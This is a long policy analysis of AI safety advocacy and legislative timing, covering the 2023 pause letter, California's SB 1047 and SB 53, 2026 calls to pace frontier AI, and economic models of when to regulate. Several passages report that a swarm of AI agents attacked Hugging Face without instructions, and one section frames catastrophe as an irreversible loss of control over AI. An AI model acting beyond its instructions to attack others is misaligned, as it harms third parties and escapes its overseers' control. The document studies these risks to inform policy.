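On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell were among those who signed it. According to CBS News, no major AI company heeded the letter, and Musk was then quietly founding his own AI company.

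On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement, which asked for no particular policy. In July, seven companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. President Biden signed his executive order on AI in October, and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed a declaration on AI risk at Bletchley Park in England in November.

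There is little sign that the pause letter used up political capital. Ten weeks later, the companies that had ignored it were willing to warn of extinction in a statement that made no demands. Bengio signed the letter in March, and by November the British government had chosen him to lead an international scientific report on AI safety. The letter may even have helped by making the later statement look moderate.

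Events moved so quickly that it is difficult to credit either document. ChatGPT was a few months old, GPT-4 had just come out, and Geoffrey Hinton had left Google in May to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Governments might have acted in 2023 without any letters. The gains also did not last very long, since Trump later revoked Biden's order.

The early campaign may have partly discredited the word "pause". Amodei now wants to slow AI development, but he stresses that "pacing" doesn't mean halting training, and he says pausing in 2023 would have made no sense. Campaigners' tactics have changed too. When Max Tegmark, the institute's president, organised a later statement against superintelligence, he told CBS News that he didn't expect the companies' heads to sign, because they felt unable to stop while competing with each other. He wanted to stigmatise the race until the US government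 stepped in.

### SB 1047 and SB 53

California is a clearer example because the same senator, Scott Wiener, wrote both a strong bill that failed and a weaker one that passed. He introduced the strong bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Before the final votes, Wiener gave up several provisions, including a new state agency to oversee frontier models and the attorney general's power to sue a negligent company before any harm occurred. Both houses passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He signed the weaker bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025.

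| Provision | SB 1047, as vetoed | SB 53, as signed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duty not to release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut a model down completely | Required | Not required |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes |
| Reports of serious safety incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
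| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum fine | A share of the cost of training the model | $1 million per violation |

Some critics of SB 1047 were more favorable to SB 53. Anthropic had asked for amendments to SB 1047 and then said only that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but it endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI and Meta had opposed SB 1047, and both spoke politely of SB 53 once it was law. Newsom's change mattered most, since he had vetoed SB 1047. His veto message objected that the bill selected models by their size and cost, regardless of how they were used. SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ calculations, so this objection can't have been decisive. SB 53's lighter duties and the weaker opposition from industry seem like better explanations.

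The defeat helped SB 53, the later bill, in at least one way. When Newsom vetoed the first bill, he announced that a group of experts would advise him on what to do instead. The group's final report, in June 2025, recommended transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener rewrote SB 53 to match the report, which made it awkward for Newsom to veto. Legislators had also spent most of a year learning about frontier AI.

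A large request can make a smaller one look reasonable. In a 1975 experiment, Robert Cialdini and colleagues asked students to take a group of young offenders on a day trip to the zoo. About 17% agreed. When the researchers first asked other students to do two hours a week of unpaid counselling for at least two years, everyone refused, but 50% then agreed to the trip. Something similar may have happened in Sacramento. But the students faced no organised opposition and heard the second request moments after the first.

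Opponents of AI regulation also organised, partly in response to SB 1047. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the measure by 99 votes to 1. That August, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of a political fund with more than $100 million to spend against candidates who favoured strict AI laws. States had proposed hundreds of AI bills by then, so SB 1047 was only part of the reason. Still, a believer in the stock model can fairly say that advocates spent political capital on the strong bill and got only the weak one.

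Within about a year of SB 53, members of Congress were again discussing the provisions that Wiener lost. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is adding to the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, audit requirements for companies whose AI systems help build new models. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (AP, 2026) reports that some members of Congress want certain companies to keep a "kill switch". Losing in California clearly didn't end interest in either idea, but it's harder to say whether the loss is the reason that interest lasted, because the summer of 2026 gave legislators new reasons to consider them.

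### The calls to slow down in 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) describes it as asking the US government for tools to slow AI down if that becomes necessary. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that senior executives signed it. According to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (thezvi), OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it.

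The contrast with March 2023 is striking, but the two letters asked for different things. The employees wanted the government to develop the means to slow AI development, in the spirit of the reporting rules that Shulman had welcomed, but did not ask anyone to stop. New York lawmakers soon went further. In a letter of 4 September, they called on the companies to negotiate a pacing framework immediately, one that outsiders could verify, because AI was likely to move faster than governments could (New York State Assembly, 2026).

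Amodei published his essay on 12 September. He said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without instructions to do so. He proposed that every leading company let independent evaluators work inside it with the same access as an employee, that companies in democracies coordinate on limits to the pace of progress, and that democratic governments then try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he agreed about pacing and told reporters that his company had been discussing it for weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

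Governments were much less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump refused, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance. Alberto concluded that no slowdown would happen. Later that month Trump signed an accord with the heads of six technology companies, but AP describes it as voluntary and largely concerned with internal and external auditors. Amodei got some support for his evaluators but no limit on the speed of AI development.

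In the elections of 3 November, Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Lau and colleagues cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. More than two dozen House members from both parties have since formed a caucus on AI safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei asked for a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit the speed of AI self-improvement and pace frontier development, though he still called a pause infeasible and undesirable. thezvi replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that even the best practice Anthropic hopes to spread is "woefully inadequate". By early December, Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, and a new group called Irreplaceable had launched a seven-figure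 campaign to halt all frontier AI development, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s.

Much of this fits Shulman's predictions. Company heads who had ignored a call to pause in 2023 asked for a slowdown once AI was automating AI research, and they cited fresh evidence of danger. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks that two events did more than anything else to win support in Congress, namely the attacks on Hugging Face and the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, who left with a public warning. He doesn't credit the pause movement. (Coxon's warning was itself a piece of campaigning, so the events weren't entirely separate from the advocacy.)

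Elmore could reply that the idea of slowing down already existed by the summer of 2026. Amodei's essay refers readers to the 2023 letter, though only to disagree with it. And if Alexander's fear about goodwill had been right, three years of street protests might have kept the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic from supporting a slowdown, but both supported one. They may have had their own reasons, however. The leading companies have an interest in rules that stop rivals from overtaking them, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

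There is also some sign that winning builds political capital, as Hubinger described. Nat Purser, who works on US policy for a research institute that supports mandatory audits, told AP that she was more hopeful about federal regulation than she had been a year earlier. She said the public was more engaged and several states had passed laws, which put pressure on Congress. If she is right, SB 53 has done some good beyond its modest provisions by adding to that pressure.

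Congress could pass a strong bill knowing that Trump would probably veto it. Overriding the veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so even if every Democrat supported the bill, it would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. People who think campaigns build political capital would expect the defeat to prepare the way for a later law, as the veto of California's SB 1047 did. Those who think campaigns use it up would expect members to resent having taken a risky vote for nothing, as House Democrats did in 1993 after they passed a BTU energy tax that the Senate dropped.

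### The missing comparison

Nobody can observe what would have happened in 2023 if the extinction statement had come out without the pause letter, or in California if Wiener had begun with SB 53. Newsom might have signed a modest bill in 2024, in which case starting with the stronger bill delayed the law by a year. Or perhaps he signed SB 53 only because vetoing the earlier bill had embarrassed him.

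New York may have benefited from California's defeat without suffering one of its own. Its governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, although the state had never had a strong bill vetoed. But New York's legislators had watched the fight over SB 1047, and the final text borrowed heavily from SB 53, so the law's passage doesn't show that the defeat in California was unnecessary.

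A more serious problem is that AI kept improving throughout. Public concern would probably have risen between 2023 and 2026 with no campaigns at all, and an organisation that campaigns while concern is rising will appear to have caused the rise. An AP-NORC poll in September 2026 found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, but we can't tell from that figure how many were persuaded by PauseAI and how many had read about Hugging Face. The cases also come from a cause that is doing well. If a premature demand had permanently ruined some other proposal in 2023, hardly anyone would now remember it as a test of political capital.

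The new Congress could provide better evidence. Some members will sponsor Sanders's ban or a freeze, while others with similar districts and voting records won't. If the ban fails, researchers could check whether the sponsors were more or less willing than the others to sponsor the next AI bill, and whether they did worse at the following election. The comparison would be imperfect because members choose what they sponsor, but it would test the two models on the people whose votes an adviser needs.

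## Policy windows and the time laws take

If the adviser works for a congressional committee, she will have new members to advise in January 2027, many of whom promised voters they would act on AI. Their interest may fade within the year, and any law they pass could take longer than that to bind anyone. Both possibilities affect G, the gain from asking now if AI arrives early.

### How a window opens

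In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon asked why some ideas suddenly become law after years in which nobody in power took them seriously. He interviewed people in and around the US government in the late 1970s, mostly about health and transport, and concluded that problems, proposals and politics develop largely independently. Officials come to see some condition as a problem, often after a disaster. Specialists draft proposals and argue over them for years, whether or not anyone has asked for them. Elections and shifts in the public mood change what politicians will support. A policy window opens when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and a favourable political moment coincide.

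In 1970, for example, the Nixon administration was worried about the cost of medical care and wanted a health policy of its own. Paul Ellwood, a doctor from Minneapolis, proposed health maintenance organisations, which charge patients a fixed fee for all their care. The administration took up the idea within weeks, but Congress didn't pass a law to support it until the end of 1973.

Policy windows close when officials leave or attention shifts. They also close when people feel they have dealt with the problem, so an adviser who gets her disclosure rules in 2027 may find that Congress thinks it has finished with AI.

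Some policy windows are predictable. A new Congress meets in January of every odd year, but AI progress depends on chips, money and research ideas, which don't follow that calendar. If transformative AI arrives in mid-2028, only one new Congress, in 2027, will meet before then. If it arrives in mid-2031, there will be three, and if it arrives in mid-2036, there will be five. Missing the 2027 window is therefore a much greater loss to someone who expects transformative AI in 2028 than to someone who expects it in 2036.

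In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and two members of the House introduced a bill on frontier AI. Congress had a problem and a proposal, but it was about to turn to the elections. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* on 16 September that the chance to act before the vote was "essentially shut". Two weeks later, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), the only measure Congress could still plausibly pass was a weak one on the electricity costs of AI.

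Other windows open unexpectedly. Lau and colleagues describe how a suspected Chinese espionage case involving the chipmaker Nvidia revived several bills on chip exports in November. Members of Congress had already written the bills, so they could immediately try to attach them to the annual defence bill.

### Too much for one window

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and politicians who had never thought much about AI soon wanted to know what to do about it. In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, Anton Leicht (2024), now a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, judged that the resulting policy window had been too small for what safety advocates tried to push through it. He noted that SB 1047 had failed and left behind an organised opposition. The EU had passed its AI Act, but had used up a lot of goodwill and made the law unpopular in the member states that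 matter most to AI. President Biden's executive order was in danger, and Trump revoked it seven weeks later. Leicht doubted that all this work had made a comprehensive safety law by 2028 much more likely.

He thought that part of the trouble was asking for rules about systems that didn't exist yet. Such rules impose immediate costs on companies but make nobody's life better this year. To win support, advocates had to describe the dangers vividly. Some officials came to believe that AI-designed pathogens were a more urgent threat than they were, and when evidence suggested that the current risk was limited, the advocates lost credibility. In the two-period model's terms, they incurred part of c before any deadline had passed.

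Leicht would have put more effort into institutions such as the AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States. The institutes met little resistance, gained expertise quickly and could advise governments when the next policy window opened.

Leicht's criticism assumes that there will be another policy window. He concedes that his view is less persuasive if AI could become very dangerous in a sudden jump, and that people who thought they had only one chance should, if anything, have pushed harder. Someone with Toby Ord's median of 2038 can accept Leicht's criticism, but someone who expects AI in 2028 might reply that 2023 was one of the last years in which a government could start work on a slow law and finish it in time.

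### The window forecast for 2027

In January 2026, *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* (Leicht 2026) forecast another window. Leicht expected deadlock until the midterm elections, because Democrats could probably get better terms on any law afterwards and could meanwhile campaign against the administration's record. A law might pass early in the new Congress, when few members would be content to have done nothing about AI. The window would close from about late 2027, when presidential candidates would start using AI to distinguish themselves from rivals in their own party, because people who want to campaign on an issue have a reason not to settle it first.

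By early December 2026, only Leicht's prediction of deadlock could be checked, and it was correct. He was less accurate about the campaign. As late as August, in ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, he said he wouldn't be surprised if the midterms were fairly quiet on AI. But voters passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

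The new Congress will have several proposals to consider. The July bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require incident reports and independent audits, and would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Crowell & Moring's list also includes a compulsory off switch, liability for hacking by AI agents and a ban on superintelligence.

Observers disagree about whether any strong bill can become law. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects a bill tougher than the FRONTIER Act to pass in the first few months of 2027. With 56 senators, Democrats need only four Republicans to end a filibuster, and he thinks Trump, who hates losing, may turn on the advisers who told him to resist regulation. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* predicts hearings and subpoenas first, and says many proposals may make no progress before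 the 2028 election. Wiblin agrees with Hashim that 60 votes are within reach but thinks the veto will be hard to overcome. He sees better prospects for measures that both parties already like, such as making companies protect their models from Chinese theft.

Hashim wrote the morning after the election, and his case depends on Trump changing his mind, since he had refused in September to slow AI down. Leicht expected Trump to sign for a different reason, because vetoing a rare agreement in Congress would embarrass Vice President JD Vance, who is likely to run in 2028. But Leicht was imagining a compromise that gave Republicans something they wanted, probably pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state laws. In Broadband Breakfast's *Midterms Could Change the Politics of AI* (2026), the former official Blair Levin predicted that Democrats would refuse to override state laws broadly and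 Trump would refuse to sign a bill that left them in place. Since then Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, has proposed that the act leave stricter state laws in force, which makes Trump less likely to sign it.

The window therefore seems open for modest measures but very narrow for anything like the slow decade. It may also close a little later than Leicht thought. He assumed majorities so thin that a few ambitious members could block a bill, but the Democrats now have votes to spare in the House. In the Senate they still need Republicans, several of whom may be running for president.

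### From proposal to binding force

Even a successful vote is some way from a rule that companies must obey.

| Measure | Proposed | First binding duty | Time taken | Complication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biden's executive order on AI | Signed October 2023 | January 2024: developers report on their largest models | 3 months | Revoked January 2025 |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months | Signed December 2025, then amended |
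| Colorado's AI Act | April 2024 | January 2027, for the law that replaced it | 33 months | Postponed, then replaced in May 2026 |
| EU AI Act: banned uses | April 2021 | February 2025 | 3 years 9 months | |
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2025 | 4 years 3 months | No fines until August 2026 |
| EU AI Act: high-risk uses, such as hiring | April 2021 | December 2027 | 6 years 7 months | Postponed from August 2026 |
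| EU AI Act: high-risk AI in regulated products | April 2021 | August 2028 | 7 years 3 months | Postponed from August 2027 |

California's SB 53 was the fastest law here, becoming binding about twelve months after it was introduced. The European figure for general-purpose models is a little unfair because it counts from the Commission's 2021 proposal, which didn't define such models, as Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023) points out. Those rules became binding 20 months after the political agreement of December 2023.

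Suppose that work on each route starts again on 1 January 2027 and goes at the same pace, and that transformative AI arrives in mid-2028, mid-2031 or mid-2036.

| Route | Binds from | In time for 2028? | In time for 2031? | In time for 2036? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Executive order | April 2027 | Yes | If the next president keeps it | If later presidents keep it |
| State law at California's pace | January 2028 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
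| State law at New York's pace | Late 2028 | No | Yes | Yes |
| State law at Colorado's pace | Autumn 2029 | No | Yes | Yes |
| EU law, banned uses | October 2030 | No | Yes | Yes |
| EU law, general-purpose models | April 2031 | No | Just | Yes |
| EU law, high-risk uses | August 2033 | No | No | Yes |
| EU law, regulated products | April 2034 | No | No | Yes |

Someone who expects advanced AI in 2028 has time only for an executive order or a quickly passed state law. If it arrives in 2036, there is time for every route, but an executive order is the least reliable because any new president can quickly revoke it.

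These delays can change the adviser's decision. In the first example of the two-period model, G was 4 and the net loss from a false alarm was 2. Suppose she thinks an early arrival is equally likely in any month of 2027 or 2028, and a measure helps only if it binds before AI arrives. An executive order would be in time for 21 of the 24 months, so G falls to 3.5 and her break-even probability rises from 33% to 36%. A law at California's pace would be in time for half of the months, which lowers G to 2 and raises the break-even probability to 50%. At New York's pace, G is 0.33 and the break-even probability is 86%. With a forecast of 40%, only the executive order would be worth asking for loudly, but the legislators she advises can't issue one.

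The figures somewhat overstate how long laws take to have an effect, because companies often prepare for a law before it binds them and legislatures move faster in a crisis. President George W. Bush signed the Patriot Act, which greatly extended police and surveillance powers, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. But in other ways the figures make legislation look faster and more certain than it is, because they leave out bills that never pass and count a law as effective on the day it starts to bind, when the agency that enforces it may still be hiring.

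### The danger of legislating too early

Governments have to decide what laws will say, so the delays in those tables don't by themselves justify starting every law immediately. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, recalls that a few years ago most policymakers saw AI as another consumer app, and admits that even willing ones would have struggled to design the right rules. He says this is why Anthropic and many safety advocates asked for transparency laws, chip export controls and better data, which kept options open.

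David Collingridge described this problem, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to control, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time people can see the harm, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. For example, American refiners began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s. A few scientists warned of poisoning but couldn't prove that exhaust fumes would harm the public. When the government began to phase lead out in the 1970s, millions of engines needed it, and the ban for road vehicles wasn't complete until 1996.

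Collingridge advised governments to prefer decisions they could easily correct. Short timelines make his dilemma worse, because the evidence may come only months before the harm, and some of the harm may be permanent.

In *A Moving Target* (July 2025), Leicht describes how EU lawmakers kept aiming the AI Act at the technology of the day. They first planned to regulate particular uses of AI. When general-purpose models arrived, negotiators added rules based on how much computation a developer used to train a model. Soon afterwards, developers found that a model could do much better if it computed for longer before answering, so the amount of training computation became a less reliable guide to what a model could do. Leicht thinks SB 1047's threshold would have had the same problem.

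The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 came close to the best American reasoning models in January 2025, yet by most estimates its training took less than half of the 10²⁵ calculations at which the EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk. Legislators have still kept using such thresholds. The FRONTIER Act covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, the same figure as in SB 53.

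Leicht concludes that nobody yet knows enough to write a comprehensive AI law. He still wants transparency rules and protection for whistleblowers, which would be useful whatever form AI takes. But he warns advocates not to rely on small requests. A politician who hears that AI is the most dangerous technology in history, and is then asked to support a reporting form, may doubt the danger or look for a cause with a better solution. If Leicht is right, the adviser's modest option has a political drawback that the two-period model leaves out.

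In *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, Leicht suggests that policies for superintelligence will become viable only after human-level AI is in wide use, when voters care and experts can see what comes next. Until then, he would prepare governments for lost jobs and international tension so that they can still make sensible decisions. However, he assumes that human-level AI and superintelligence will arrive years apart. Ajeya Cotra has estimated that the period of very rapid progress might last about twelve months. If so, a legislature that waited for that period to begin would have to match California's pace to have a law in force by the end of it.

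#### Rules that provoke pre-emption

An early state law can also lead its opponents to seek a federal law that overrides it. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131 of them, according to a trade group's count reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In May 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, negotiated a shorter version, then changed her mind and joined Democrats in proposing to remove the moratorium. The Senate removed it on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1.

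Leicht thinks the states' win was much closer than the final tally suggests. Once the moratorium was sure to lose, few senators had any reason to defend it publicly.

Trump then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In February 2026 the White House wrote to a leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill on AI safety plans and incident reports. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In May, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on the lawsuits against the original, according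 to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

Early state laws did provoke a backlash, which killed or weakened at least some of them. But Congress has passed no pre-emption law, and the attempts to pass one have apparently used up some of their supporters' political capital too. At the panel where Levin spoke, Joel Thayer of the Digital Progress Institute complained that people now call even narrow proposals "a gift to big tech" before discussing what is in them.

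A federal freeze would also require predicting how AI will develop. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, told a conference in December 2026 that a proposed three-year freeze on state laws was too long because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Three years is also too long to leave a threshold unchanged.

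### Amending a law instead of waiting

The usual reply to Leicht is that a legislature can correct an early law. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission change the 10²⁵ threshold and parts of the list of high-risk uses through delegated acts, which take effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. A Verfassungsblog post from December 2023, just after negotiators had reached a deal on the act, favoured such powers because the normal legislative procedure is cumbersome, but acknowledged that they shift decisions away from elected representatives. California's SB 53 requires a state department to recommend changes to the law's definitions every year.

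Amendments can weaken a law as easily as strengthen it. The most important changes to the European act so far have postponed its duties, and Colorado removed many of the duties in its own law. Companies have lobbyists in place whenever a legislature reopens a law, while the public may have lost interest by then. Even so, both places still have an AI law that legislators can build on if they want stricter rules.

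Agencies may be more durable than rules. Biden's order on AI lasted less than fifteen months, but the US AI Safety Institute, which his administration set up in the same week, still exists. The Trump administration has renamed it twice, and it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) expects the new Congress to ask how leadership and staff changes have affected the center's capacity and independence. If Congress passes a law that requires model testing, it can assign the work to the center's existing staff, if enough of them remain. New York's RAISE Act also creates an office to oversee AI developers, and the EU has had an AI Office since 2024.

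Chris McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues in *The Coming AI Backlash* that the longer Washington puts off serious policy, the more likely it is to end up with a badly designed reaction to a crisis. He fears rules that fail to protect Americans and also damage the country's lead in AI. An adviser who persuades her committee to wait for better information can't be sure that the committee will use it calmly. Leicht's objection applies mainly to laws that specify in detail how companies must build AI, so a law that creates an inspectorate and lets it set the details seems a reasonable answer to both men.

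### Measures written in advance

*Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* suggests a way to prepare for strong measures without asking for them yet. Jess Whittlestone, who advises on AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, wrote it after the Paris summit of early 2025, where US Vice President JD Vance said he wasn't there to talk about AI safety. She recommends making better arguments for safety and finding policies that also serve aims governments already have, such as preparing for cyberattacks. She also accepts that political interest will rise and fall, and wants people to start drafting regulation that could pass only after a striking new capability or a serious accident.

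This is close to what Kingdon's specialists did, and it has worked in other fields. Congress could pass the Patriot Act in six weeks partly because the Justice Department had been asking for many of the powers it granted for years. But members had little time to read the act, and a proposal that is ready first may pass even if it is not the best one.

The adviser risks much less credibility by drafting a bill than by asking for one. She can write a bill for the slow decade, including who would check compliance and how it would end, and set it aside. If AI progress stalls, she has lost some weeks of work, but nobody on the committee has a failed forecast to hold against her. Leicht gives another reason to draft a bill. He thinks that opponents of the moratorium struggled more in 2025 because they couldn't say clearly what laws they hoped to pass, and that a good proposal can sometimes widen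 the policy window it needs.

However, he doubts that Congress will accept a clever safety bill just because one is ready. In his forecast for 2027, legislators have their own priorities, such as child safety and jobs, and drop whatever gets in the way. He therefore advises advocates to build their aims into those priorities. For example, a child-safety bill could require age checks, or it could require companies to test whether their chatbots flatter and deceive users. Those tests would also help with more capable systems. Whittlestone would add that the benefit to children has to be genuine, because an adviser who hides another purpose in a bill risks her reputation for honesty.

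Having a finished draft saves less time than one might expect. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months after its introduction, but the governor's review, the amendments and the wait for the law to take effect took another 19 months. An adviser who expects AI in 2028 should pay as much attention to the start date in her draft as to its definitions, and check that an existing agency could enforce it from the first day. She will also have to keep updating the draft, because a bill written in early 2024 would probably have defined dangerous models by the scale of their training alone, and within a year DeepSeek-R1 would have fallen below the threshold.

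## Waiting for evidence, and measures that hold up on any timeline

An adviser who has drafted a strong bill and put it away still has to decide when to propose it. She could wait a year and ask for the slow decade only if AI progress by then supports the request. The benefit of keeping the choice open until she knows more is called option value.

### What a year of waiting is worth

In the first example of the two-period model, with a gain of 4 units, a net loss of 2 and a forecast of 40%, asking now has an expected value of 0.4. Suppose early arrival means arrival in 2028, and she will know for certain by January 2028 whether it is coming. She can then ask only if it is, and otherwise lose nothing. If a request in 2028 would still gain the full 4 units, waiting has an expected value of 40% of 4, or 1.6. The option value is the difference, 1.2 units, which equals the expected loss from a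 false alarm if she asks now.

A later request will usually achieve less. If it achieved a quarter as much, waiting would be worth 0.4, the same as asking now, and if it achieved less than that, she should ask now. A law at California's pace takes twelve months to become binding, so a bill introduced in January 2028 would be too late for AI that arrives that year, and waiting would be worth nothing. An executive order takes about three months. If AI is equally likely to arrive in any month of 2028, an order would be in time for nine of the twelve, and waiting would be worth 1.2.

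Preparation can restore some of the option value. If a finished draft and an agency with trained staff cut the time a law takes to six months, the law would be in time for half of the months, and waiting would be worth 0.8, twice as much as asking now.

The evidence will also be imperfect. Suppose it reveals early arrival only half the time and gives a false warning in a fifth of the late cases. Then, even with a quick executive order, waiting is worth 0.36, slightly less than asking now. So waiting is better if good evidence comes while there is still time to act on it, and someone who expects AI within two years has reason to doubt that it will come in time.

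### Whether harm appears with time or with use

Economists have studied a similar choice about how fast to adopt a risky technology. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy in which every industry can switch to a technology that improves faster than the old one but may turn out to be harmful. If it does, some industries that have switched will be unable to switch back. Every year that passes without a disaster makes it less likely that one will ever come. A planner who wants the best result for society should let an industry switch when

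αN − O > μλη × [O / (ρ − g) + (δ − α)N / (ρ − h)]

O and N are the quality of the old and new technologies, and α is how well the new one suits the industry, so the left side is the extra output the industry would gain at once. On the right, μ is the current probability that the new technology is harmful, λ is the rate at which a disaster would appear if it is, and η is the chance that the industry cannot switch back. The bracket is everything a stuck industry would lose from the disaster onward, where δ is the damage, ρ is the discount rate, and g and h are the growth rates of the old and new technologies.

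Acemoglu and Lensman's example starts with a 20% chance that the new technology is harmful. If it is, the disaster takes 20 years to appear on average. Half of the industries that have switched by then cannot switch back, and each of these suffers damage worth one to five times its output. When the new technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, every industry stays on the old technology for about 18 years under the formula, by which time the estimated risk has fallen to 9%. Full adoption takes about 40 years. If the new technology raises growth to 3.8%, full adoption takes almost 60 years, because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong.

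Acemoglu and Lensman also find that private firms adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. As a partial remedy, they suggest barring the technology from the most dangerous industries until the risk is low enough.

The calculation does not show that society should take 40 years to adopt transformative AI. It works only if growth stays below the discount rate, which is 4% in the example, and an economy growing ten times as fast as today's would far exceed that. The planner also learns just by waiting, whether or not anyone uses the technology.

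Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes that last assumption. In his model, harm comes to light only if people use the technology, and wider use makes it more likely to come to light. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 unit in each of two periods, does 3 units of damage per period if it is harmful, and has a 40% chance of being harmful. Using it for one period has an expected value of 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, so a planner who ignored learning would refuse. But full use will show her whether it is harmful. If it is, she can stop. If it isn't, she gains another unit in the second period, which is worth 0.9 to her today. The total is −0.2 + (0.6 × 0.9) = 0.34, so she should go ahead. (Gans's manuscript has a sign wrong in the general formula. With the sign corrected, she should go ahead at any risk below 49%, compared with 33% if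 she ignored learning.)

The answer changes if she can't withdraw the technology. She should not use it at all if the risk is 40%, but at 35% she should adopt it at a little under half of full scale, accepting some permanent damage in return for information.

People learn about AI in both ways. Laboratory tests find some dangers before release, but it took working agents to show that a swarm of them would attack Hugging Face without instructions. A company can also switch off a model on its own servers, but it can't recall one it has published for download. Gans's argument is good for many of the harms he had in mind, such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks. It is much weaker for an AI takeover, because nobody would get a second period in which to apply the lesson.

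Both models are about using AI, whereas the slow decade would limit the development of stronger systems. The adviser could therefore accept Gans's argument and still ask for a slowdown, since people would keep using existing AI systems and learning from their failures in the meantime.

### What a delay has to achieve

Slower development makes AI safer only if somebody uses the time well. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) asks how much safety research would have to accomplish for a government to keep two promises at once. The first is to hold the monthly chance of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of control over AI, under a ceiling. The second is to let no stage of AI development come more than a year late, so that a rival country can't take the lead.

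Gan takes most of his figures from the AI Futures Project. At full speed, getting from an automated coder to AI that beats top human experts at virtually everything takes 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. Without protection, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research would have to halve the danger almost six times. If a company put all of its computing power into safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, and the work would take at least 17.2 months in total. Development can last at most 30 months, the original 18 plus a year's delay. Both promises can therefore hold only if safety research is at least 57% (17.2/30) as productive as Gan assumes.

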